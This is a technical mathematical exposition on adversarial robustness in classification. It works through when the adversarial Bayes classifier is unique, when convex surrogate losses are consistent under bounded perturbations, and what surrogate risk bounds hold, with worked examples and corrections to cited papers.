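The interval always has lower error than the whole line or the empty set. Beyond b(ε), p0(x + ε) is larger than p1(x − ε), so extending the interval to infinity on one side adds more error on class −1 than it removes on class +1. By symmetry, extending it on the other side as well increases the total error by the same amount and gives the whole line. With equal weights, the empty set has the same error as the whole line. The adversarial Bayes classifier is therefore unique up to degeneracy at every radius.

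| ε | b(ε) | Robust error of (−b(ε), b(ε)) | Robust error of the ordinary Bayes classifier (−1.36, 1.36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.36 | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| 0.25 | 1.82 | 0.408 | 0.423 |
| 0.5 | 2.35 | 0.455 | 0.519 |
| 1 | 3.57 | 0.494 | 0.741 |

At ε = 0.5 the boundary has moved outwards by 0.99, almost twice as far as the adversary can move a point. Leaving it where it was would give an error above 1/2, worse than predicting the same label everywhere. In most of Frank's other examples, the boundaries stay within ε of the ordinary ones. Frank proves that they must do so in two situations. In one, the total density is uniform on a finite interval and η is continuous and equals 1/2 at only finitely many points. In the other, every label is certain and the total density is continuous and positive on an interval. Such results shorten the search in the first step of the procedure.

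Uniqueness at every radius can also matter little in practice. At ε = 2, the interval is still the only optimal classifier, but its robust error is less than 0.00001 below 1/2, so no realistic amount of data would distinguish it from a constant prediction.

Frank states the result too generally, for all weights that satisfy the peak condition. The proof treats the empty set and the whole line as having the same error, but their errors are λ and 1 − λ. When λ is at least 1/2, this doesn't affect the result, because the empty set is no better than the whole line. When λ is smaller, the robust error of the empty set can be as low as that of the interval. With λ = 0.4 and the same widths as before, the peak condition holds (0.4 against 0.3), and the robust error of the interval reaches 0.4 at ε ≈ 0.106. The empty set has the same error, so uniqueness fails at that radius, and the robust error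 of a sequence that minimises a convex loss can remain at about 0.665. At larger radii the empty set is the only optimal classifier. Frank's published paper on consistency uses this example only with equal weights, for which the claim is correct.

### A single bad radius

In another of Frank's examples the densities are straight lines on [−1, 1]:

p0(x) = (1 + x)/6 and p1(x) = (1 − x)/3

Class −1 has mass 1/3 and becomes more common towards the right, while class +1 has mass 2/3 and becomes more common towards the left. The endpoint equations have the solutions

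a = (1 − ε)/3 and b = (1 + ε)/3

The slopes of p0 and p1 are 1/6 and −1/3 everywhere, so b satisfies the second-order condition and a does not. For ε below 1/2, where b is still more than ε inside the data, the candidates are the empty set, the whole line and (−∞, b). Their robust errors are 2/3, 1/3 and

(1 + b + ε)²/12 + (1 − b + ε)²/6 = 2(1 + ε)²/9

The half-line is better than the whole line when (1 + ε)² < 3/2, which means ε < √(3/2) − 1 ≈ 0.225. Above that radius the whole line is the only optimal classifier, and at exactly that radius the two tie.

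| ε | Robust error of the half-line | Robust error of the whole line | Worst limit for a convex loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.269 | 0.333 | 0.269 |
| 0.2 | 0.320 | 0.333 | 0.320 |
| √(3/2) − 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.444 |
| 0.3 | 0.376 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The last column follows from the size of the tie. At the critical radius, b is about 0.408. Under attack, the half-line correctly classifies the −1 data to the right of b + ε ≈ 0.633, which the whole line gets wrong, but it misclassifies the +1 data to the right of b − ε ≈ 0.184. Each of these portions has mass exactly 1/9. The masses that the two classifiers misclassify from class −1 therefore differ by 1/9, so the tied mass is twice that, 2/9, and a minimising sequence for the convex loss can end up 1/9 above the optimum, at 4/9.

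As in the uniform example, changing the prediction at a single point is enough to reach this worst case. If the half-line classifier also predicts +1 at x = 0.8, the adversary can fool it on all of class −1, because every −1 point to the right of 0.633 is within 0.225 of 0.8. The adversary can still fool it on the same +1 data as before, so the robust error is 1/3 + 1/9 = 4/9.

### A stronger adversary cannot add intervals

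The calculation for the straight-line densities covers only ε < 1/2. For larger radii, Frank uses a theorem that applies when the data has a density and occupies a single interval, and the label is uncertain at almost every point. Under these conditions, a regular optimal set for a larger radius has no more intervals, and no more gaps, than a regular optimal set for a smaller one, counting only the parts within the adversary's reach of the data at each radius. In the example, the whole line is the only optimal set at ε = 0.4 and has no gaps, so no gap can appear at any larger radius.

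Suppose we relabel an interval (a, b) as +1 inside a region labelled −1. Under attack, the classifier then gets the +1 data between a + ε and b − ε right, and the −1 data between a − ε and b + ε wrong. As ε grows, the first range shrinks and the second grows. An interval that reduces the adversarial error at a larger radius therefore reduces it even more at a smaller one, so the optimal set for the smaller radius must include it. The full proof also covers intervals close to existing boundaries, where these ranges overlap.

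The printed theorem needs one exception, which appears in its supporting lemma. If the empty set and the whole line are both optimal at the smaller radius, they are both optimal at every larger one. Choosing the empty set at the smaller radius and the whole line at a larger one raises the number of intervals from 0 to 1. This happens with the two normal distributions of equal variance when ε is at least 1.

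### How common are ties?

In each of these cases, uniqueness fails when two sets of different shapes tie for the lowest robust error. With equal means and equal weights, the empty set and the whole line tie at every radius, but this doesn't affect uniqueness because the interval has a lower error than either.

How long a tie lasts depends on how fast the errors rise. Suppose the endpoints of a set are in their best positions and ε increases slightly. Moving the endpoints has no first-order effect, since the derivative there is zero, so each right endpoint contributes

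p0(b + ε) + p1(b − ε)

to the rate at which the error rises, and each left endpoint contributes p0(a − ε) + p1(a + ε). For the straight-line densities this gives 4(1 + ε)/9, which is indeed the derivative of 2(1 + ε)²/9. The empty set and the whole line have no endpoints, so their errors stay constant. Two shapes that tie at one radius therefore separate again unless their rates are equal. This explains why a single bad radius is a natural outcome, and also why the failures that last do so. The empty set and the whole line both have rate zero, so if they tie for the lowest error once, they tie forever. In the earlier uniform example, where uniqueness fails at every positive radius, the densities are flat on each side of 0 and every boundary in the tied interval has the same rate.

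For data on a bounded interval, a tie is usually unavoidable, though it may occur at only one radius. Suppose both labels are possible at almost every point, and that without an adversary some classifier beats both constant predictions. At small radii the optimal set has an endpoint. At large radii no endpoint can be more than ε inside the data, so only constant predictions remain. The lowest robust error changes continuously with ε, so at the radius where constant predictions take over, a constant prediction and a limit of the other optimal sets are both optimal. This limit set has an endpoint at least ε inside the data, so by Frank's rule it cannot be equivalent to a constant prediction. Every such distribution therefore has at least one radius at which uniqueness fails and convex losses are inconsistent. Data spread over the whole line can avoid such a radius because the boundary can keep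 moving outwards as ε grows, as it does for the normal distributions with equal means and equal weights.

For most bounded data, uniqueness therefore fails at some radius, so it matters only whether it holds at the radius in use. If that radius is drawn from a continuous range, it has zero probability of exactly equaling an isolated bad value. It may well fall close to such a value, though, and there uniqueness guarantees only the limit of the robust error.

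These examples cannot show how many bad radii a typical distribution has, because Frank chose densities for which the endpoint equations have one or two solutions. A density with many peaks could produce many candidates and many changes of shape, with a tie at each change. The argument about rates also does not rule out that two sets, both with endpoints, have errors that rise together over a range of radii. Frank observes that failures are often confined to a few radii when the classes have different masses, but leaves the explanation as an open problem.

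## What is known in higher dimensions and for small radii?

Frank's procedure works on the real line because an optimal classifier there is determined by a few endpoints. In two or more dimensions the boundary is a curve or a surface, and no general procedure lists all the optimal classifiers. We can still prove uniqueness in some cases, because a single optimal attack without ties is enough to prove it.

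### Boundaries too irregular to list

On the line, the procedure removes short intervals and then fills short gaps. In higher dimensions, we start with an optimal set A and keep only the balls of radius ε that fit inside it, which removes every part of A too thin to contain such a ball. A +1 point is safe from attack only if the whole ε-ball around it lies in A. We keep all these balls, so the adversarial error on class +1 does not increase. We can treat the complement in the same way. For data with a density, Frank proves that every optimal set is equivalent to one that is a union of ε-balls, and also to one whose complement is a union of ε-balls.

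On the line, a single optimal classifier can have balls touching every boundary point from both sides. Frank points out that Bungert and colleagues found a distribution in the plane for which no optimal classifier has this property. A variant of their square with four data points shows how this can happen for balls of radius ε.

Suppose the data are spread evenly over four discs of radius ε/2, centred at (±1.5ε, ±1.5ε), with opposite corners sharing a label. The adversary can move a point anywhere within 1.5ε of the centre of its disc. These larger discs touch but don't overlap, so the lowest robust error is zero, and an optimal classifier must label all four larger discs correctly. The origin lies in the gap between them. Any disc of radius ε that contains the origin has a centre c with |c| ≤ ε. The squared distances from c to two opposite corners add up to 2|c|² + 9ε², which is at most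 11ε². If the disc overlapped neither of the larger discs at those corners, c would be at least 2.5ε from both centres, and the sum would be at least 12.5ε². The disc therefore overlaps at least one larger disc from each opposite pair, and so overlaps both a +1 region and a −1 region.

The origin therefore lies in a passage too narrow for a disc of radius ε, whichever label it gets. Relabelling the passage creates an equally narrow one for the other class. The method of listing candidates doesn't work with this irregularity, but the classifier is still unique up to degeneracy because every optimal set has no adversarial error on class −1.

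Balls of radius ε matter because the first-order condition depends on them. Take Euclidean distance and a smooth boundary. At a boundary point x, let ν be the unit normal pointing out of A, and let κ₁, κ₂ and so on be the principal curvatures, counted as positive where A bulges outwards. If we push a small patch of the boundary outwards, the adversary can exploit new −1 data around x + εν but loses some +1 data around x − εν. The curvature makes the outer patch larger and the inner patch smaller, so at an optimum

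p0(x + εν) ∏(1 + εκᵢ) = p1(x − εν) ∏(1 − εκᵢ)

In one dimension there is no curvature, and the formula reduces to the earlier equation for an endpoint. It holds only while balls of radius ε fit on both sides of the boundary, because otherwise the surfaces at distance ε from the boundary develop folds. Even when the formula holds, the unknown is an entire surface.

Bungert and colleagues prove that, with Euclidean distance, there is always an optimal set with a fairly smooth boundary. Over short distances, the boundary's normal direction changes by at most a constant multiple of the cube root of the distance. Balls on both sides would require a stronger bound, proportional to the distance itself. The theorem also doesn't settle uniqueness, which concerns all optimal sets, because it covers only one well-chosen set.

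### When the adversary can merge the classes

The next two results follow in a few lines from the earlier test of whether some optimal attack leaves no tied mass. They do not come from the literature.

Let m0 and m1 be the masses of the two classes, and divide each class by its mass to get two probability distributions. If their Wasserstein-∞ distance is at most 2ε, we can pair points from the two distributions so that the points in each pair are at most 2ε apart. The adversary can then move both points to their midpoint. After this attack, the two normalized classes have the same distribution, so the probability of label +1 is m1 at every attacked point.

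The lowest possible error on this data is the smaller of m0 and m1. Always predicting the larger class has that same robust error, so the attack is optimal. If the classes differ in size, η* = m1 is not 1/2, so there are no ties and the classifier is unique. If they are equal in size, both constant predictions are optimal and the classifier is not unique, as with the ball of evenly mixed data.

Bounded data always has such a merging radius. In the earlier example with straight-line densities, the classes differ in size and merge at radius √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414, so uniqueness holds from there on. It also holds at every smaller radius above 0.225, because the adversary only has to pair the smaller class with part of the larger one. On bounded data, uniqueness holds at every sufficiently large radius unless the classes are equal in size, in which case it fails at all of them. This partly explains Frank's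 observation that uniqueness often fails at only a few radii when the classes differ in size.

For classes of equal size, the merging radius is also the smallest radius at which constant predictions are optimal. Pydi and Jog showed that an optimal transport cost determines the lowest robust error. When the two classes are paired to minimize the share q of mass whose partner is more than 2ε away, the lowest robust error is (1 − q)/2. This error reaches 1/2, the error of a constant prediction, only when every point has a partner within 2ε. García Trillos and Murray extended the formula to classes of unequal size.

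A small difference between the class masses restores uniqueness but offers little practical protection. With masses 0.499 and 0.501, a function can oscillate around zero, misclassify every point under attack, and still have a logistic risk within about 0.000002 of the minimum.

### Normal distributions in any dimension

Suppose the two classes are normally distributed with means μ0 and μ1 and the same covariance σ²I. Let λ be the share of data with label +1, and let D be half the distance between the means. The adversary can move each point by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, where ε < D.

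The adversary shifts all the −1 data by ε towards μ1 and all the +1 data by ε towards μ0. The best classifier for the shifted data is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the line through the means. To push a −1 point into this half-space, the adversary can do no better than move it straight towards the boundary, which is the direction of the shift. The same is true for pushing a +1 point out. The half-space therefore has the same robust error on the original data as it has ordinary error on the shifted data, so both the half-space and the attack are optimal. Ties occur only on the boundary hyperplane, which has probability zero, so the classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

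*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019), by Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, also characterises the Gaussian case exactly, using optimal transport. The usual method in higher dimensions is to find one optimal classifier by matching it with an attack. Frank leaves open whether this method can find the full equivalence classes. It can for these distributions, because the matching attack has no ties.

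Once ε reaches D, the classes merge. Equal classes therefore have a unique classifier exactly when ε < D, as on the line, whatever the number of dimensions. Unequal classes have a unique classifier at every radius. The boundary lies at a distance

σ² ln((1 − λ)/λ) / (2(D − ε))

from the midpoint of the means, measured towards μ1. With λ = 0.4 and σ = D = 1, this is 0.41 at ε = 0.5, 2.03 at ε = 0.9 and 20.3 at ε = 0.99. The boundary moves off to infinity as the classes merge, so the half-space turns into the constant prediction −1 without a tie on the way.

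The argument extends to any norm and any common covariance matrix. The adversary shifts the classes by whichever allowed vector makes them hardest to tell apart, and the half-space that is best for the shifted data is again optimal. Suppose the means differ by 2 in one coordinate and by 0.4 in another, σ = 1, and the adversary can change each coordinate by up to 0.5. The adversary can cancel the difference in the second coordinate, so the optimal classifier ignores that coordinate. If the classes are equally likely, its robust error is 0.309, compared with 0.333 for the ordinary Bayes classifier, which uses both coordinates.

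### Following the boundary from ε = 0

García Trillos and Murray start from the ordinary Bayes boundary and track how it moves as ε grows. On the line, differentiating the equation for a right endpoint b gives

db/dε = −[p0′(b + ε) + p1′(b − ε)] / [p0′(b + ε) − p1′(b − ε)]

and left endpoints obey a similar equation. Suppose the densities are continuously differentiable and cross at finitely many points, with different slopes at each. They prove that the set they get by solving these equations is then optimal for all radii up to some positive ε₀. Their proof certifies this set with a matching transport plan. It doesn't follow changes such as two endpoints meeting and disappearing, which is why it covers only small radii.

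In higher dimensions, each boundary point starts to move outwards at the speed

v = −[∂p + p(κ₁ + κ₂ + …)] / [∂p0 − ∂p1]

where p = p0 + p1 and ∂ is the derivative in the outward direction. The boundary drifts towards sparser data and flattens where it is curved. For normal distributions with equal means, equal weights and standard deviations 1 and 2, the +1 region is a ball, and the formula gives

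v = 5/3 − (1 − 1/d)/ln 2

The boundary moves outwards at a rate of 1.67 on the line, 0.95 in the plane and 0.37 in ten dimensions. It moves more slowly in higher dimensions because curvature pulls it inwards. García Trillos and Murray prove that this evolution gives optimal classifiers for small ε only if it has regular solutions, and they leave open when such solutions exist.

Neither result shows that every other optimal set is equivalent to the one constructed. Frank hopes that uniqueness holds at small radii when the Bayes classifier is unique and the distribution is sufficiently regular, but leaves the general question open. Some regularity is necessary, because in the example with uniform data, where the densities jump exactly at the boundary, uniqueness fails at every positive radius.

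On the line, Frank's procedure shows that the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy for small enough ε when the densities are smooth on a bounded interval. The argument requires p0 and p1 to be continuously differentiable up to the ends of the interval, and to be equal at only finitely many points, all inside it, with different slopes there. When ε is small, every solution of the endpoint equations must lie close to one of these crossings. Near each crossing there is exactly one solution for a left endpoint and one for a right endpoint, and the second-order condition rules out one of the two, which leaves finitely many candidate sets. As ε tends to 0, the robust error of each candidate tends to the ordinary error of its limit. Only one candidate has the Bayes classifier as its limit, so for small enough ε it has lower robust error than all the others.

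How small ε must be for uniqueness depends on how quickly the label probabilities change. Suppose that in the uniform example the probability of label +1 rises linearly from 1/4 to 3/4 between −w and w, for some small w, instead of jumping. Uniqueness then holds for ε below w and fails for ε just above w.

### Close to the Bayes classifier, but not unique

The robust error of a set is its ordinary error plus the mass of correctly labelled data within ε of the boundary. Bungert and colleagues write this second term as ε times a kind of perimeter that gives more weight to the boundary where data is dense. Adversarial training therefore balances ordinary accuracy against a short boundary, and accuracy matters most when ε is small.

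*Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022), by Leon Bungert and Kerrek Stinson, proves under mild regularity conditions that as ε → 0, adversarial classifiers converge, along subsequences, to a Bayes classifier with the smallest perimeter. An adversary can therefore remove some ambiguity when there are several Bayes classifiers. For example, the two classes might have the same density q on an interval, with −1 data to its left and +1 data to its right. A boundary anywhere in the interval is then equally good at ε = 0, but for small ε the best boundary is where q is lowest. Several Bayes classifiers can still share the smallest perimeter. On the ball of evenly mixed data, both constant predictions have zero perimeter because neither has a boundary.

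When the Bayes classifier is unique, Morris and colleagues bound how fast the adversarial Bayes classifier converges to it as ε shrinks. They assume continuous densities that don't change too steeply near the boundary, some data everywhere, and a gap |p1 − p0| that grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. Within any bounded region, the two classifiers are then at most a constant times √ε apart if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and a constant times ε if it is smooth. Earlier work by Morris and Murray had given the rate ε^(1/(d+2)), which barely shrinks with ε when the dimension d is large.

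A rough calculation explains the square root. Cutting off a corner of size h mislabels a volume of about h^d, where the densities differ by about h, so the ordinary error rises by about h^(d+1). The cut also reduces the boundary's area by about h^(d−1), which lowers the added error from perturbations by about εh^(d−1). The increase and the reduction in error balance when h is about √ε.

These theorems cover every optimal classifier, but they don't imply uniqueness. All the optimal sets may lie within a small distance of the Bayes classifier and still differ from one another by about as much. This can happen under conditions almost as good as those that Morris and colleagues assume. On [−1, 1], let

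p0(x) = 1/3 for x ≤ 0 and (1 − x)/3 for x > 0

p1(x) = (1 + x)/3 for x ≤ 0 and 1/3 for x > 0

Both densities are continuous inside the interval, and p1 − p0 = x/3, so the Bayes classifier is (0, ∞). But whenever |a| ≤ ε, both p0(a − ε) and p1(a + ε) equal 1/3, so the half-line (a, ∞) satisfies the endpoint equation. Each of these half-lines has a robust error of (1 + 2ε)/3, which is the minimum when ε is below 1/4. No right endpoint satisfies both conditions, so the only other candidates are the constant predictions, which have an error of 1/2.

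The share lost from class −1 differs by 2ε/3 between the two extreme half-lines. Uniqueness therefore fails at every radius below 1/4, even though each optimal boundary lies within ε of the Bayes boundary. At ε = 0.1 the lowest robust error is 0.40, but a sequence that minimises a convex loss can stay at 0.467. This happens because both densities have a kink where they cross. So Lipschitz continuity is not enough for the result Frank hopes for, but continuous differentiability is enough on a bounded interval if the densities cross at different slopes.

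In higher dimensions, the corresponding statement for smooth densities is still open. The one-dimensional argument relies on every optimal set being equivalent to one that satisfies the endpoint equations. Morris and colleagues say it is not known whether any regularity of the adversarial classifier's boundary can be assumed in advance. They avoid the problem by comparing the classifier with versions of itself that have a ball removed, which is enough to bound distances.

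### Adversaries that pay for distance

Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, prove uniqueness in any dimension, assuming only that each class has a density and a connected support. This doesn't contradict these examples, because the theorem concerns a different problem. Their adversary has no fixed radius. It can move a point any distance, and it maximises the classification error minus a total penalty for moving points. The classifier may also give probabilities instead of definite labels.

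The theorem assumes that the cost is a strictly convex function of the displacement, grows faster than the distance, and satisfies a technical condition on its shape. One example is (‖x − x′‖/ε)^k with k > 1. A fixed radius corresponds to a cost of 0 up to ε and infinity beyond it. This cost is not strictly convex, and Kim and Kwon exclude it as too singular. The power costs in the example approach it as k grows, but the theorem does not carry over to the limit. In the uniform example, uniqueness fails at every positive radius even though both classes have densities and connected supports.

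The difference shows up clearly on the two touching intervals from earlier, where a boundary anywhere between −ε and ε is optimal for a small fixed radius ε. Now let the cost be (|x − x′|/ε)² and set s = ε√(2/3). The adversary moves the −1 data between −s and 0 to the right by s/2 and the +1 data between 0 and s to the left by s/2. On the region where they meet, |x| ≤ s/2, the only optimal classifier predicts +1 with probability

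1/2 + sx/ε²

which rises from 1/6 to 5/6. The cost fixes these values because moving a point slightly further is never free.

Kim and Kwon prove that the optimal attack is unique. For two classes, they prove the same for a pair of functions called potentials, which give the lowest combined value of correct classification and moving cost for each data point. They also say that the robust classifier is then unique, but in this example it is unique only where attacked data lands. At x = 3s/4, where no attacked data lands, any probability of +1 between 0.958 and 1 is optimal.

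The potentials are not unique if the adversary pairs up all the data of both classes, because one potential can then rise by a constant while the other falls by the same amount. Such a pairing is possible only when the classes are equal in size, as in the merging argument.

Kim and Kwon use three classes to show that, at a fixed radius, a small change in the data can abruptly change the lowest robust error. They place one class at each of the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each with a third of the data, and measure distance by adding the absolute changes in the two coordinates. With ε = 1, the adversary can move all three classes to the origin, so the lowest robust error is 2/3. If the third point is even slightly farther from the origin, the adversary can merge only the other two classes, so the lowest error drops to 1/3.

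With a fixed radius, a strictly convex loss doesn't guarantee uniqueness either. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, note that even the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for training neural networks, may have several optimal classifiers, because predictions at points the adversary can't reach from the data don't affect the risk. They suggest that a more general notion of uniqueness would be needed, like one already studied for two classes.

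## How fast does the robust error fall when uniqueness holds?

If the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy, the robust error of every minimising sequence tends to the optimum, but consistency doesn't guarantee how fast. In practice, training stops at a function whose surrogate risk is still, say, 0.001 above the minimum, and that function's robust error could still be far from optimal. A *surrogate risk bound* limits the excess error of any function (the amount by which its robust error exceeds the lowest possible) in terms of its excess surrogate risk, which we call s.

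For convex losses, no single bound can cover every distribution with a unique optimal classifier. In the earlier case with class masses 0.499 and 0.501, the optimal classifier is unique, yet a function within 0.000002 of the minimal logistic risk can misclassify every point under attack. Frank proved in her paper on surrogate risk bounds that the bound for a given distribution depends on how close η* comes to 1/2.

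### The bound without an adversary

Take a convex loss φ that is consistent in the ordinary sense, and a point where f predicts the less likely label. The error there exceeds the best possible by θ = |2η − 1|. The conditional risk is at least φ(0), as the introduction showed, so it exceeds its minimum by at least

Ψ(θ) = φ(0) − C_φ*((1 + θ)/2)

A mistake that costs θ in error therefore costs at least Ψ(θ) in surrogate risk. The function Ψ is convex because C_φ* is concave, so averaging over the data gives

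Ψ(R(f) − min R) ≤ R_φ(f) − inf R_φ

Bartlett and colleagues proved this bound and showed that no function larger than Ψ gives a bound that holds for all distributions. The bound is informative when Ψ(θ) > 0 for every θ > 0. Frank shows that a loss is consistent exactly when C_φ*(η) < φ(0) for all η ≠ 1/2. For convex losses, this is equivalent to the condition on Ψ.

For the hinge loss, Ψ(θ) = θ, so the excess error is never larger than the excess risk. For the logistic and exponential losses, Ψ(θ) is at least θ²/2 and close to it when θ is small, so an excess risk of s guarantees an excess error of at most √(2s). The excess error can therefore be much larger than the excess risk. For example, if every point has label +1 with probability 0.55, the zero function predicts −1 everywhere and has an excess error of 0.1, but its excess logistic risk is only 0.005.

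*A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) proves upper and lower bounds showing that the square root is the general rate for smooth losses of this type. However, *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (2025) constructs smooth convex losses with a linear bound by pairing each loss with a suitable rule for turning outputs into predictions.

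Another way to get a linear bound is to assume something about the data. The square root comes from points where the labels are nearly tied, and Massart's noise condition excludes them by requiring |η − 1/2| ≥ α at almost every point, for some fixed α > 0. Every mistake then costs at least Ψ(2α) in surrogate risk, and no mistake costs more than 1 in error, so

R(f) − min R ≤ [R_φ(f) − inf R_φ] / [φ(0) − C_φ*(1/2 − α)]

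*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proves tight linear bounds under this condition for the logistic and exponential losses. The bounds apply to functions whose surrogate risk is close to the minimum.

### A linear bound under attack

Frank carries the linear bound over to the adversarial setting by imposing Massart's condition on the attacked data. Suppose some attack that maximises R̄_φ leaves |η* − 1/2| ≥ α at almost every attacked point. Then every function f satisfies

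R^ε(f) − min R^ε ≤ (3 + √5)/2 · s / [φ(0) − C_φ*(1/2 − α)]

where s is now the excess adversarial surrogate risk. Compared with the ordinary bound, the only new factor is (3 + √5)/2 ≈ 2.618.

For α = 1/4, the hinge loss has φ(0) = 1 and C_φ*(1/4) = 0.5, so s is multiplied by 2.618/(1 − 0.5) ≈ 5.2. For the logistic loss, the denominator is 0.693 − 0.562 = 0.131, so s is multiplied by about 20.

| α | Multiplier, hinge loss | Multiplier, logistic loss |
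|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| 0.25 | 5.2 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 130 |
| 0.05 | 26 | 523 |

The multipliers grow without limit as α falls to 0. They must, because convex losses are inconsistent when attacked data is tied. They grow like 1/α for the hinge loss and like 1/α² for the logistic loss.

The theorem also covers the non-convex losses that are consistent for every distribution. They satisfy C_φ*(1/2) < φ(0), so we can take α = 0 and use the same multiplier for every distribution. Frank and Niles-Weed had already proved a bound of this kind for the ρ-margin loss. The adversarial risk of that loss is never below the robust error and has the same minimum, so the excess robust error is at most s. The general theorem gives a bound of 5.2s for this loss, which suggests that the theorem's constant is not the best possible.

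If the lowest possible robust error is zero, the proof takes one step. When the adversary can fool f on a +1 point, f is zero or negative somewhere within reach, so the worst loss there is at least φ(0). The same holds for class −1. Averaging over the data gives

R^ε(f) ≤ R_φ^ε(f)/φ(0)

and the lowest surrogate risk is zero too, so this is again a linear bound. It applies when the classes are at least 2ε apart and the data has a density. An adversarial logistic risk of 0.01 then means that the adversary can fool the classifier on at most 1.4% of the data.

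### Where small outputs cause trouble

When the optimum is not zero, the proof follows each data point x to the point x′ where the optimal attack puts it. For a +1 point, four quantities matter:

- v is 1 if the adversary can fool f somewhere within ε of x but f(x′) > 0, and 0 otherwise;
- e is the excess ordinary error at x′, equal to |2η* − 1| if f predicts the less likely label there and 0 otherwise;
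- g is the worst loss within ε of x minus the loss at x′;
- h is the excess conditional risk at x′.

The average of v + e, taken over both classes, is the excess robust error, and the average of g + h is the excess surrogate risk, so it is enough to show v + e ≤ K(g + h) at every point. With c = φ(0) − C_φ*(1/2 − α), the ordinary bound gives e ≤ h/c, which leaves only v to bound. To do this, Frank splits the data into three regions using a threshold β > 0.

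1. Where v = 0, there is nothing more to prove.
2. Where v = 1 and f(x′) ≥ β, the loss at x′ is at most φ(β), while the worst loss in the ball is at least φ(0). So g is at least φ(0) − φ(β), which pays for v.
3. Where v = 1 and 0 < f(x′) < β, the output can change sign within the ball while the loss barely moves, so g can be close to zero. The functions ±1/n on the ball of evenly mixed data work this way.

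In the third region, both f(x′) and −f(x′) are below β, so the conditional risk at x′ is at least φ(β) whichever label is more likely. Massart's condition keeps the label probabilities at x′ at least α away from 1/2, so the minimum conditional risk is at most C_φ*(1/2 − α). Therefore h is at least φ(β) − C_φ*(1/2 − α).

The constant K depends on the threshold β, which we choose so that φ(β) = φ(0) − tc for some t between 0 and 1. When f(x′) ≥ β, we get g ≥ tc, so K = 1/(tc) is enough. When f(x′) < β, we get h ≥ (1 − t)c, but h must account for both v and e, which requires K = [1 + 1/(1 − t)]/c. These two values of K are equal when t² − 3t + 1 = 0, which gives t = (3 − √5)/2 and K = (3 + √5)/(2c).

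### Noise before and after the attack

Frank gives an example where the condition on η* is easy to check. The data is uniform on two intervals, [−1 − δ, −δ] and [δ, 1 + δ], separated by a gap of width 2δ. The probability of label +1 is 1/4 on the left interval and 3/4 on the right.

Suppose ε ≤ δ. Let f take the best output for η = 1/4 to the left of 0 and the best output for η = 3/4 to the right. The adversary cannot move any data point across 0, except possibly the two at the edges of the gap, which have no mass. The adversarial surrogate risk of f therefore equals the lowest ordinary surrogate risk, and no function can have a lower adversarial risk. Leaving the data in place is thus an optimal attack, so η* = η and the linear bound applies with α = 1/4. The lowest robust error is 0.25, and any function within 0.001 of the minimal logistic risk has a robust error of at most 0.27.

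This guarantee fails as soon as ε exceeds δ. For ε slightly above δ, every half-line (y, ∞) with |y| ≤ ε − δ has the same robust error, 1/4 + 3(ε − δ)/4. The earlier uniform example is the case δ = 0. Its attack, adjusted for the gap, shows that these half-lines are optimal as long as ε − δ < 1/3, and it leaves a tied mass of 3(ε − δ)/2. The robust error of a minimising sequence can then stay 3(ε − δ)/4 above the optimum forever, so no bound that tends to zero with s can exist.

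The original data satisfies Massart's condition with α = 1/4 throughout, whatever the radius. The condition on η compares the labels at a single point, but the adversary can bring together −1 data from one place and +1 data from another. Each label is three times as common as the other in the place it comes from, and where they meet they can be exactly balanced. The condition fails in Frank's uniform example for the same reason. (Her later paper cites the block example instead, by mistake. There the classifier is unique at every radius.)

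An attack can also create a margin that the original data lacks. One example has two normally distributed classes of equal width, with 40% of the data labelled +1. Before the attack, η passes continuously through 1/2, so Massart's condition fails for every α > 0. If ε is at least half the distance between the means, the adversary can make the two distributions identical, so η* is 0.4 everywhere. The linear bound then holds with α = 0.1, though for the logistic loss it multiplies s by 130.

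Except when the robust error is zero, it is an open question which assumptions about the original data guarantee that Massart's condition holds after the attack.

### When attacked data comes close to a tie

With two equally weighted normal distributions, uniqueness holds for ε below half the distance between the means, but Massart's condition fails at every such radius. The best attack shifts both classes towards each other by ε. Let σ be their standard deviation and

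D = μ1 − μ0 − 2ε

the distance between the shifted means. (The example as printed gives this attack for μ1 − μ0 < 2ε. The inequality should be the other way round, as it is in the paper's appendix.) With x measured from the midpoint,

η*(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−Dx/σ²))

so η* takes every value between 0 and 1. Only the point x = 0 is exactly tied, but there is data arbitrarily close to a tie.

For such cases Frank proves a general bound, which needs only uniqueness up to degeneracy. It uses the function

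P*(|η* − 1/2| ≤ r)

which is the amount of attacked data within r of a tie. Let H(r) be the smallest concave function that is nowhere below it, and let u = Ψ⁻¹(s/6). Then

R^ε(f) − min R^ε ≤ 6u + 6√(−2e·H(u)·ln(2H(u)))

where e is the base of the natural logarithm. This form holds while H(u) ≤ 1/(2e) ≈ 0.18. For larger values the printed formula keeps the square root, but the proof supports only replacing it by 1, and a bound of 6 or more on an error rate is no information.

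The proof uses the same three regions, but the threshold β now depends on η*. An output that the adversary can exploit incurs a penalty of at least half of Ψ(|2η* − 1|), which vanishes near a tie (η* = 1/2). H measures how much of the data has such a small penalty. If no mass is tied, H(r) tends to 0 as r does, and so does the bound.

For the normal distributions we can find how fast H grows from zero. The slope of η* at x = 0 is D/(4σ²), so to first order η* lies within r of 1/2 when |x| ≤ 4σ²r/D. The density of the attacked data at 0 is exp(−D²/(8σ²))/(√(2π)σ). Multiplying it by the width of the interval, 8σ²r/D, gives

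P*(|η* − 1/2| ≤ r) ≈ [8σ/(√(2π)D)] · exp(−D²/(8σ²)) · r

The slope grows like 1/D as ε approaches half the distance between the means, so the bound weakens and fails when D = 0.

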